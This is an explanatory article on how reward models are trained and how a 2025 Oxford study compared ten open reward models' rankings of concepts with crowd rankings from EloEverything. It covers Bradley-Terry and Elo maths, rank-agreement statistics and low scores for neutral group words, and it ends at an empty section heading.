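# Agreement between reward models and people on the ranking of concepts

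## What is a reward model, and how can it rank concepts?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. AI developers train reward models on records of people choosing between pairs of answers, then use the models' scores to train chatbots. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually treat the reward model as a disposable tool, and few people outside the laboratories look at one.

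In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford used ten openly available reward models to rank things, people and ideas from best to worst. They compared the results with a ranking made by volunteers on a website called EloEverything. If reward models pick up something like human values from the recorded choices they are trained on, the two rankings should be similar. How much to expect from that comparison depends on what goes into a reward model.

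### From a rater's choice to a score

Developers build a reward model from a language model, called its base model. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma has about 256,000. Both vocabularies include bits of computer code, emoji and stretches of white space. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Often the base model has also had some training as an assistant.

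The other ingredient is preference data, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its own. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever they liked and picked one of two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model, for example into using toxic language or planning a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* reply, which was then treated as the worse one in training. Anthropic largely relied on the workers' intuition about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

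OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines a helpful model as one that helps the user solve their task, and a harmless model as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. This collects comparisons efficiently, because four ranked answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36. When a user asked for something harmful and the two aims conflicted, the raters prioritized helpfulness during training.

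The "human preference" in preference data is an average over people who often disagree. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Developers turn the base model into a reward model by replacing its last layer, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with a small layer that has a single output. This new layer usually takes as input the network's internal state at the last token of the answer, so its output depends on the prompt and the answer as a whole. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes this arrangement with code.

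### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters make choices between pairs, while a reward model scores one answer at a time. The link between the two is a statistical rule of 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every option has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that the chance of a judge choosing A over B is A's share of their combined strength, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. If one writes each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ can be any number, the rule becomes

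$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

and $r$ is the score that the reward model puts out.

If two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the chance that a rater prefers the first answer is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

Training runs this backwards, from known choices to unknown scores. For each recorded comparison, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

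$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$$

If the rater chose the first answer, the loss is $-\ln 0.82$, or about 0.20. If the rater chose the second, the loss is $-\ln 0.18$, or about 1.70. Each correction raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's. Its size is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the rater rejected, so the correction is more than four times as strong in the second case. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the data only once, because the model otherwise starts to fit the particular examples too closely.

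Reward models predict people's choices fairly well. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, they predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other. Bai and colleagues also checked the predicted probabilities and found that, for a model trained only on helpfulness data, how often raters preferred the higher-scoring reply followed the Bradley-Terry curve very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that raters preferred the higher-scoring reply a little more often than the formula predicted.

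The reward model then replaces the human raters. The chat model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm also penalizes the chat model for moving too far from its starting version. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, and no human labelled the answers. This stage is one part of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

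### Why ranks and not raw scores

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 102.0 and 100.5, but the probability is still 82% and the loss is unchanged. The training data therefore doesn't determine the zero point of the scale.

The free constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, because raters only compared answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and a score of 1 for a piece of tax advice therefore give no reason to think the poem was the better answer. This matters little to developers, because two reward functions that differ only by such a prompt-dependent constant lead to the same optimal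 chat model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

In the Oxford study, Christian and colleagues gave all ten models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer, a method they call exhaustive token search. The average score over the tokens that all the models share ranged from −30.4 for a model by the developer Skywork to +16.6 for one by the developer nicolinho. Skywork's second release of the same 27-billion-parameter model averaged −9.3. These differences do not mean that one model evaluates the world more favorably than another.

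The spread of scores also differs, with a variance of about 12 for the first Skywork model and below 0.001 for another of the ten. Gaps between scores should be comparable across models trained strictly by the Bradley-Terry rule, because a gap of 1.5 always means an 82% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred. But some developers used other methods, such as quantile regression or a mixture of separately scored objectives, so the gaps may not be comparable across all ten models.

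Ranks avoid these problems. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so any transformation of the true reward that preserves the order is sufficient. Their argument is about picking good answers, but it also makes order the natural thing to compare across models.

A ranking discards the size of the gaps between scores. In the list for a small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" comes first with a score of 4.56 and "felicity" second with 4.47. The formula converts that gap into a 52% preference for "LOVE", which is close to a coin toss, but the ranking counts it as one full place. Where thousands of items have nearly the same score, a slightly lower score can put an item much further down the list.

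### How to get a verdict on a concept

A concept judgement here means a verdict that one thing, person or idea is worth more than another, made outside any conversation or task. People can say directly whether they value freedom of the press more than sliced bread, but a reward model can't compare the two directly because it takes only a prompt and an answer as input.

A reward model can rank concepts if each concept is entered as the complete reply to the same prompt asking for the greatest thing of all. The model scores "Freedom of the press", then "Sliced bread", and so on down the list, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. Because many items are several words long, Christian and colleagues changed the prompt to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

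The prompt stays the same throughout, so its unknown constant is the same for every item and cancels out of every comparison. The Bradley-Terry model allows scores from a single reward model to be compared only in this setting. Ranking the 7,530 items on the volunteers' list takes 7,530 scores, whereas showing people every possible pair would take about 28 million questions. Because each item gets a single number, the scores also cannot produce the cycles that human choices can, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

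Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had done something similar on a small scale. To test whether their reward models favoured one gender, they scored short dialogues containing the sentence "The [occupation] is a [gendered term]", using 76 occupations and 12 matched pairs of terms, such as "mother" and "father". They noted that the scores were "not directly meaningful" and looked at the differences between them instead. The scores varied at least as much between words for the same gender as between genders.

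Christian and colleagues also tried to identify finished chat models' favourite things from the probabilities the models gave to each possible next token. Common openers like "The" and "A" crowded the top of the lists, though the researchers add that a different prompt might have helped. The reward model's scores had less of this problem because they rate an answer and are not supposed to measure how likely somebody is to begin a sentence with that word.

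### Judging answers and judging concepts

The raters read whole answers to practical requests and were not asked to compare individual concepts, such as gravity and a sports bra. In OpenAI's data for training the reward model, 46% of the prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Another 12% were open questions, 11% were brainstorming, and most of the rest were chat, rewriting and summaries. The raters' opinions of love or computers entered the data only indirectly, through the answers in which those words happened to appear and the words around them. Ranking concepts is therefore a fairly demanding test of how the training generalises.

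There is a decent case that a reward model will generalise. Christian and colleagues describe reward models as "generalizable proxies for human preference", and training a chat model relies on this, because the chat model keeps producing answers that no rater has seen. Reward models do generalise to some new material. Anthropic's reward model picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons that the company's researchers had compiled to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Human participants in another laboratory's test had averaged 75%. A model that can do this has learned more than the habits of a few dozen crowdworkers, and its base model was trained on an enormous amount of writing about what people love and fear.

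In the same test, however, the reward model was confidently wrong on three of the comparisons. In the worst of them, it rated a polished but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections far above a plain admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suspect these errors occurred because the text was written by people, while the model had been trained only on answers written by other models. They trust the model's probabilities only for material that resembles its training data, and a reply consisting of a single noun resembles that data very little.

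A result from the Oxford study shows that the form of an answer can outweigh its content. Using an automated search for short strings with high scores, Christian and colleagues found that the Gemma-based model which gave "LOVE" 4.56 gave 9.05 to the same word with a pair of asterisks on either side, the marks that chat models use for bold type. The prompt was the same, so the scores are comparable, and the formula converts the difference into a 99% preference for the version with asterisks. Raters' liking for tidy formatting might explain this as a judgement of answers, but it is meaningless as a judgement of love, because the concept is the same in both. Listing every concept as plain text removes the effect of the asterisks, but a concept's name can still be too curt or too crude to be a good *reply* from an assistant, even if there is nothing wrong with the concept itself.

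The ranking might also be an accident of how one question was worded. In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that short answers limit what one can ask, but they expanded from three prompts to 54, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The differences in values they were tracking between families of reward models persisted, which makes a fluke of phrasing unlikely. This also fits their larger claim that a reward model is "not a blank slate". Where the raters' choices give no guidance on a concept, its score presumably comes from the base model.

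## How is a reward model's ranking compared with a human one?

Christian and colleagues obtained rankings from reward models by exhaustive token search and by scoring a fixed list of concepts that people had already ranked on EloEverything. Only the scores on the fixed list can be compared with human rankings, but the token search shows which answers score highest when nobody has chosen the candidates beforehand.

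### Every token, or a fixed list

The token search is manageable because the vocabularies are small, with 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. Christian and colleagues took the idea loosely from the programmer Bruce Dawson, who argued in 2014 that developers should test mathematical functions on all four billion values of a common number format.

The search finds answers that no questionnaire would include. The smallest of the ten models ranks "sonder" close behind "love". The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model from the same developer ranks ".assertFalse", a fragment of computer code, last.

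The method has some drawbacks. Adding a capital letter or a leading space to a word makes it a separate token, so variants of "love" take most of the first seven places in the smallest model's list. Llama and Gemma also divide text differently, so a comparison between the two families must exclude tokens they don't share. The search can't go much beyond one token, because Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers. Most concepts with a Wikipedia article have names longer than two tokens.

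The fixed list has 7,530 items averaging 2.1 words, including "Sliced bread" and "Beliefs and practices of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". The main prompt asks for the greatest "single thing, person, or concept". Christian and colleagues also tried the original one-word question and "What is the single thing, person, or concept that humans most prefer?" to check whether the result depended on the wording.

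### The ten reward models

The researchers chose their models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard that ranks reward models by how often they give the better of two answers the higher score. They took nine of the top twenty models as of 14 January 2025, aiming for variety, and added the 31st-ranked model, which was the best with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

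| RewardBench rank | Developer | Model | Base model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nicolinho | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27 billion |
| 3 | Skywork | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 | 27 billion |
| 5 | Skywork | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27 billion |
| 10 | Skywork | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
| 11 | nicolinho | QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
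| 12 | LxzGordon | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
| 17 | Ray2333 | GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | Llama 3 | 8 billion |
| 19 | Ray2333 | GRM-Llama3.2-3B-rewardmodel-ft | Llama 3.2 | 3 billion |
| 20 | RLHFlow | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Llama 3 | 8 billion |
| 31 | Ray2333 | GRM-Gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft | Gemma 2 | 2 billion |

The ten models are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because only five developers made them, all on base models from Google or Meta, and two of the Skywork models are successive releases of the same model. If eight of the ten rank a concept unusually high or low, the cause could be a single thing they share.

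None of the ten reward models is the one behind a major commercial chatbot. No major laboratory had openly released such a model when the study appeared. The results therefore describe the best public reward models of early 2025, and it is unknown how far they apply to private ones.

### EloEverything

EloEverything shows a visitor two items taken from Wikipedia, each with a picture, and asks "Which do you rank higher?" One example pits "Bike lane" against "Sliced bread". The visitor picks one, asks for more context, or skips the pair. Christian and colleagues collected the site's data on 10 January 2025, when 12,515 users had made 1,805,124 choices among 7,530 items. (Their paper prints the number of items as 7,350 in one place. Each choice involves two items, so the reported average of 479.4 pairings per item fits only 7,530.)

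Making people choose between two items is a sensible way to collect such judgements because it avoids a problem with rating scales. *Resorting Media Ratings*, the page for a program that sorts items by asking about two at a time, points out that people's ratings on a scale tend to drift or clump towards the extremes, which makes it hard to tell the mediocre from the excellent.

Users have made 1.8 million choices, but there are about 28 million possible pairs, so they have judged at most about 6% of the pairs directly. The order of the other pairs is inferred from indirect comparisons.

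Coverage is also very uneven, because users can add new items at any time. "Evolution" had appeared in 3,195 pairings and the rapper Mac Miller in only 6. The standard deviation of the number of pairings, 464.4, is nearly as large as the average. For an item that wins about half its pairings, the standard error of the win rate is about one percentage point after 3,195 pairings, two points after 479, and 20 points after 6, so Mac Miller's position is close to meaningless.

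The users chose to visit a website that asks them to compare things such as bike lanes and sliced bread. Nobody has checked whether they resemble any wider population, so the ranking is not a survey of what humanity values. Users also have no particular incentive to answer truthfully. They made 144 choices each on average, but a few may have made tens of thousands. Christian and colleagues could not check this because they had no user-level data. They call the ranking a "valuable independent baseline", which is fair because the developers of the ten models had no hand in it.

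### How Elo turns choices into a ranking

The site turns choices into ratings with the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess players. Every item has a rating $R$, and the system expects item A to beat item B with probability

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. Since $10^x = e^{x \ln 10}$, one can define $r = R \times \ln 10 / 400$, and the formula becomes

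$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

which is the rule that reward models use. One unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points. The reward gap of 1.5 that gave an 82% preference earlier would be a gap of 261 points on EloEverything.

After each choice the system corrects the rating:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ is a constant that sets the step size. Suppose sliced bread is rated 1,500, bike lanes are rated 1,400, and $K$ is 32. Bread then has a 64% expected chance of winning. If it wins, its rating rises by 32 × 0.36, or about 12 points, and if it loses, its rating falls by 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points. The rating for bike lanes moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Reward model training corrects scores on the same principle, but it adjusts a network that also scores everything else, while Elo adjusts only the two items compared.

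Elo designed the system for players whose strength changes, so ratings keep adjusting after every contest. With $K$ at 32, a rough calculation shows that an item's rating would vary around its true level with a standard deviation of about 50 points, no matter how many votes it received. An item rated 50 points above its opponent is expected to win 57% of the time. Items with few votes stay close to their starting rating. A new item that won six contests in a row against opponents at the starting rating would gain only about 86 points. Christian and colleagues don't report the site's value of $K$, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effects.

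Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, tested how much the order of the votes affects Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 contests between two language models, then recomputed the ratings with the same results in different orders. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the contests, but when it won 51%, a single ordering could easily put the weaker model ahead, and large values of $K$ made this worse. Real human votes showed the same pattern. A pair of models that split the votes 64 to 36 kept its order under all settings, while the order of a pair that split them 51 to 49 was volatile unless they averaged the ratings over many orderings. They recommend using at least 100 orderings.

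A live website normally processes its votes once, in the order they arrive. With 7,530 items on one scale, many neighbours must be nearly tied, so whether an item is 300th or 350th could depend on who voted and when. These chance differences matter much more for the rank of a single concept than for the agreement between two whole rankings, because they mostly reverse nearly tied pairs, which are a small part of the 28 million pairs.

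### Measuring the agreement between two rankings

Elo ratings and reward scores have different units, so Christian and colleagues converted both to ranks. Tied items share the average of their places, which is why some ranks in the study end in .5. They then compared the rankings mainly with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which depends on whether two rankings put each pair of items in the same order:

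$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Suppose people rank five concepts A B C D E, and a reward model ranks them B D A C E. The model reverses three of the ten pairs: A and B, A and D, and C and D. The other seven are in the same order, so tau is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$, here 70%. This conversion is useful because a tau of 0.4 sounds lower than 70% agreement, and because random shuffling would produce 50% agreement on average.

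Spearman's rho looks at how far each item has moved. If $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ is the number of items,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

In the example, A and D each moved two places, B and C one place, and E none. The squares add up to 10, so rho is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. Because the moves are squared, one item moved from the top of the list to the bottom lowers rho far more than many small shifts do. Rho is usually larger than tau on the same data, by about half when the agreement is modest, so a rho from one study and a tau from another aren't directly comparable.

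Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. For every depth $d$, one takes the first $d$ items of both rankings and finds the share $A_d$ that they have in common. The statistic is a weighted average of these shares,

$$\text{RBO} = (1 - p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

where $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. In the example the shares are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1. If $p$ is 0.5 and the overlap stays complete beyond the fifth place, the result is 0.33, because the two lists disagree about first place and first place has half the weight. If $p$ is 0.9, the result is 0.83. Rank-biased overlap suits reward models well, since the training of a chat model pushes it towards high-scoring answers and the order of the bad ones matters less. Christian and colleagues used it, along with rho, to check how similar the ten models' token rankings were to each other,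 and the picture was much the same as with tau.

All of these numbers depend on which items are on the list. If half were disasters and half were pleasures, almost any model would order most of the pairs correctly, and tau would be high. The same model would get a lower tau on a list of only pleasures, because those pairs are harder to order. For the same reason, tau is normally lower within the top 100 items than across the whole list. EloEverything's users decided what to add, so a tau from this list applies to this particular mixture of concepts.

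### How high could the agreement go?

No model can agree perfectly with people who don't agree with each other. Researchers call the best achievable result the noise ceiling.

OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which limits how often a reward model can match an individual labeler. The best possible model would always predict the majority's choice. If the labelers were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, that model would match an individual labeler 73% of the time. If they split about 84 to 16 on every pair, it would match 84% of the time. The 72.4% that OpenAI's reward model reached is therefore better than it sounds, because the highest possible score is well below 100%.

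For a ranking, the usual way to estimate the ceiling is to divide the raters at random into two halves, build a separate ranking from each half, and measure how well the two agree. One repeats this with many random divisions and takes the average. Each half contains only half the data, so the full ranking is more reliable than this average suggests. For ordinary correlations the standard correction is

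$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

and a model that had learned the group's shared taste exactly would correlate with the measured ranking at about $\sqrt{r_{\text{full}}}$. If the halves correlate at 0.8, the ceiling is about 0.94. If they correlate at 0.5, it is about 0.82. These formulas don't carry over exactly to Kendall's tau, but the idea is the same.

The ten reward models have an average tau of 0.29 with the human ranking. How good that is depends on the ceiling, which is how closely people agree with each other. If two halves of EloEverything's users agreed at a tau of 0.9, the reward models would fail to capture most of what people's rankings share. If the tau were only 0.35, the models would agree with the human ranking nearly as well as another group of people would.

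Christian and colleagues could not calculate the ceiling because the votes have to be split by user, and the site provides no user-level data. A random split would not be enough because it would put the same people's votes in both halves. If 50 people had cast most of the 1.8 million votes, the halves would agree closely even though the ranking mostly reflected those 50 people's tastes.

The average item appeared in 479 pairings, so random error in the votes is probably not the main limit on agreement. The bigger unknown is how much the users differ from one another. Even a properly computed ceiling on agreement would describe only EloEverything's visitors, whereas the ten models were trained on the choices of other people doing a different task.

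### What happens when raters want different things

Disagreement also affects the ranking inside a reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, mood or instructions. When a reward model is trained on both Anthropic's helpfulness and its harmlessness comparisons, its input doesn't include which standard the rater applied, so its single score combines both.

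A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry method provably gives option A a higher score than option B exactly when A has the higher Borda count, which is a voting rule's score for each option. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option, taken over all the options.

Training stops when no small change to a score would reduce the loss. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, this happens when each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate in the data. An option's predicted win rate rises with its score, so sorting by score gives the same order as sorting by actual average win rate (the Borda count).

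This can reverse an order that most raters agree on. Suppose a slightly risky question has three possible replies: a full answer, a careful answer and a refusal. Raters who judge helpfulness make 60% of the comparisons, and they rank the full answer first, the careful answer second and the refusal last. Raters who judge harmlessness make the other 40%, and they rank the careful answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

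| Reply | Beats the full answer | Beats the careful answer | Beats the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Careful answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer the full answer to the careful one, but the careful answer has the higher average, so the reward model ranks it first. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for the careful answer, 1.24 for the full answer and 0 for the refusal. With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 42% of raters will choose the full answer over the careful one, but 60% do.

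Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as the full answer does in the example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this failure in applying the theory to reward models. The Borda result also depends on which other options are included. Without the refusal, the full answer would win 60 to 40.

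The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. The information helps the poorer students far more than it bothers the others, but each comparison counts the same, so the reward model learns to score it low. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The ranking is still correct if the hidden differences affect all options in the same random way.

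Options that divide people rank much lower by Borda count than by average value. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a value between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their value to everybody. Options above 0.8 were worth twice their value to half the raters and nothing to the other half, which left the average unchanged. The Borda counts work out the same for an option with an average value of 0.9 and one worth 0.4 to everybody. The scores learned in the simulation closely followed the Borda counts, not the averages.

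Mixing standards has visible effects in real data too. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

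The theorem doesn't apply directly to the concept ranking because it assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any score to any option. Real reward models don't meet these conditions, and some of the ten didn't use the plain Bradley-Terry rule. The general tendency probably still holds, so an answer that one group of raters consistently puts last can score low even if most raters like it.

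EloEverything combines its users' votes in much the same way. It also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so its ranking should be close to a Borda count over the site's visitors, apart from the effects of uneven coverage and vote order. Being divisive lowers a concept's rank there too. The Borda count alone is therefore no reason to expect the two rankings to differ, but they average over different people with different aims, and over different sets of alternatives.

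### Two different tasks

People and reward models were given different questions, a difference that perfect data would not remove. Visitors to EloEverything choose which of two items they rank higher, but they aren't given a standard, so one may go by affection and another by importance to civilization. The reward models were given a prompt about the greatest thing *ever*, which is narrower and grander. English speakers also call a good invention "the greatest thing since sliced bread", so the prompt's wording may well have favored "Sliced bread".

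Visitors see pictures and can ask for more context, while the reward model gets only a title. An attractive photograph can win votes for an item, and a disturbing one can lose them. The reward model has to score every item, but visitors can skip pairs they find dull, baffling or unpleasant, so their recorded choices leave out some of the hardest cases.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the visitors express a personal taste, while a reward model scores a reply. Somebody can rank beer above democracy and still think "Beer" is a poor answer from an assistant. The alternative prompt about what "humans most prefer" narrows this gap a little, because it asks about people's preferences directly.

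These differences would probably lower the agreement even for a reward model that had learned human taste perfectly, but we can't know by how much without a further experiment. One could show people the same prompt with two titles as possible replies, without the pictures, and ask which reply is better. This would test the reward model more fairly, but it would measure what people want to hear from an assistant, which isn't quite the same as what they value.

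## Why do neutral words for sex and social groups score low?

EloEverything's volunteers rank "Human sexual activity" 45th and "Black people" about 203rd of 7,530 items, while the ten reward models rank them 5,913th and 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues think the low rankings are probably a side effect of training on harmlessness comparisons like Anthropic's, but they ran no experiment to test this.

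### From rejected answers to rejected words

People who try to provoke a chatbot often ask it to insult a group or write something obscene. If one reply complies and the other declines, raters reject the one that complies. That reply probably names the group, while a refusal often doesn't, so words such as "Muslims" appear more often in rejected replies than in accepted ones. Because these words help the reward model predict the raters' choices, training lowers their scores along with those of the insults. The words still score low when researchers later enter each one by itself as the greatest thing ever.

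A simplified reward model that adds up a weight for each word shows how large the effect could be. If only one answer in each of 100 comparisons contains "Muslims", nothing else separates the answers, and raters reject the one with the word 90 times, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when the word's weight is ln(10/90), or about −2.2. Adding 80 comparisons in which the answer with the word wins would bring wins and losses to 90 each and the weight to zero. Comparisons in which both answers contain the word equally often don't affect its weight, because it cancels out of the difference between their scores.

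Real reward models use context, so they can learn to score an insult about Muslims differently from a recipe for an Eid dinner, but only if enough accepted answers mention Muslims. A one-word reply also gives them no context. Christian and colleagues make a similar point about words for sex and identity, which suit some contexts and not others. They write that a reward model may "hedge" by scoring such words low, and they call the result "linguistic erasure".

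### Filtering the pretraining text

Toxicity filtering happens earlier, before pretraining, when developers remove web pages that a word list or a classifier marks as offensive. As a result, the model sees words for sex and social groups less often and in fewer kinds of text. This step involves no comparisons by raters and doesn't teach the model that a word makes an answer worse. But the model may learn too little about the words' ordinary and affectionate uses, which could make their scores low or just unreliable.

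*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of one such filter on C4, a large collection of English web pages. The filter dropped every page containing any word on a list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which includes "sex". Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without the filter and got 395 million pages instead of 365 million, and 198 billion tokens instead of 156 billion, so the filter had removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

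The filter disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including text in African American English and discussions of LGBTQ+ identities. It can therefore remove many of the friendlier uses of a word such as "gay", even if that word isn't on its list, because they appear on the same pages as words that are.

Other filters are less likely to remove neutral pages about sex. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a web collection whose adult-content filter uses a list of about 3.7 million website addresses. A page about sexual health passes that filter unless its site is on the list.

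Meta and Google have not released the pretraining text of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, so nobody outside the companies can measure how much filtering affected the ten reward models. Filtering could make harmlessness training lower the scores of neutral words further, because a base model trained on few ordinary uses of a word has fewer examples to offset the raters' rejections.

### Which words score lowest

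The small Gemma-based model gives "blacks" a score of −9.25 as an answer to the one-word "greatest thing" question. That is about 2.8 standard deviations below the average token and almost the same as the score for "killers" (−9.31). The 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model from the same developer ranks "homosexuals" second to last in its vocabulary. RLHFlow's model has "Democrats" and "Republicans" among its lowest twenty tokens, close to "terrorism".

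The other seven models have hardly any neutral group words among their twenty lowest-scoring tokens. Most of those tokens are crimes, acts of violence, obscenities, slurs and fragments of code. Skywork's Llama-based model also has "Syria" and "Venezuela", and nicolinho's Gemma-based model has "airlines" and "semesters". The word "sex" isn't in any of the ten lists, and the sexual terms in them are mostly vulgar, criminal or pornographic. The lists are therefore stronger evidence of low scores for neutral group words than for neutral words about sex.

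An appendix table in the same study gives sharper evidence. Christian and colleagues scored every token as an answer to a question about the "best thing ever" and to one about the "worst thing ever", then added the two scores. A bad thing should score low on the first question and high on the second, so its scores should partly cancel. A word that scores low on both is a poor answer to either question.

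Evasive answers such as "subjective", "depends" and "impossible" have the highest sums. In the small Gemma-based model, 14 of the lowest 20 tokens are neutral words for an ethnic, national, religious or sexual group. "Jews" is last, just below "Africans", "jewish" and "Asians". In the 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model, about half of the lowest 20 are either such words, including "Muslims", "Mexicans" and "lesbians", or names of political parties. The low-scoring words in Nicolinho's Gemma-based model include "Palestinian", "Aboriginal", "Tibetan" and "autistic".

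When Christian and colleagues subtracted the "worst" score from the "best" score instead, the lowest-scoring words included "war", "cancer", "death" and "slavery". No neutral group word was among the lowest twenty for any of the ten models. The scores thus seem to mark group words more as things an assistant shouldn't say than as bad things. An automated search over longer answers found the same pattern in the small Gemma-based model, with "Jews" appearing in some of the lowest-scoring replies to both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompt.

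Words for groups other than minorities also score low. "Whites" and "Germans" are among the 14 group words in the small Gemma-based model's list, and "Caucasian" is in the list of one of the Skywork models. "Republicans" appears in two models' lists, and "Democrats" appears in a third model's list. Hostile or heated text mentions all of these groups, which fits the idea that a word's score reflects the kind of text it appears in.

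Developers would want "Jews" to score low as an answer to a question about the worst thing ever, because the answer is antisemitic and a rater should reject it. The word's low score as an answer about the *best* thing is harder to defend.

A low sum can also mean that an answer is irrelevant. Nicolinho's list contains "glanced", "peninsula" and "nicknamed" as well as the group words. Ray2333, the developer of the two smaller models above, also has an 8-billion-parameter model, whose lowest entries are mostly words like "whereas" and "where" and their Chinese counterparts. The table doesn't show whether a word scored low because it is forbidden or because it is irrelevant.

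### The precedent in toxicity classifiers

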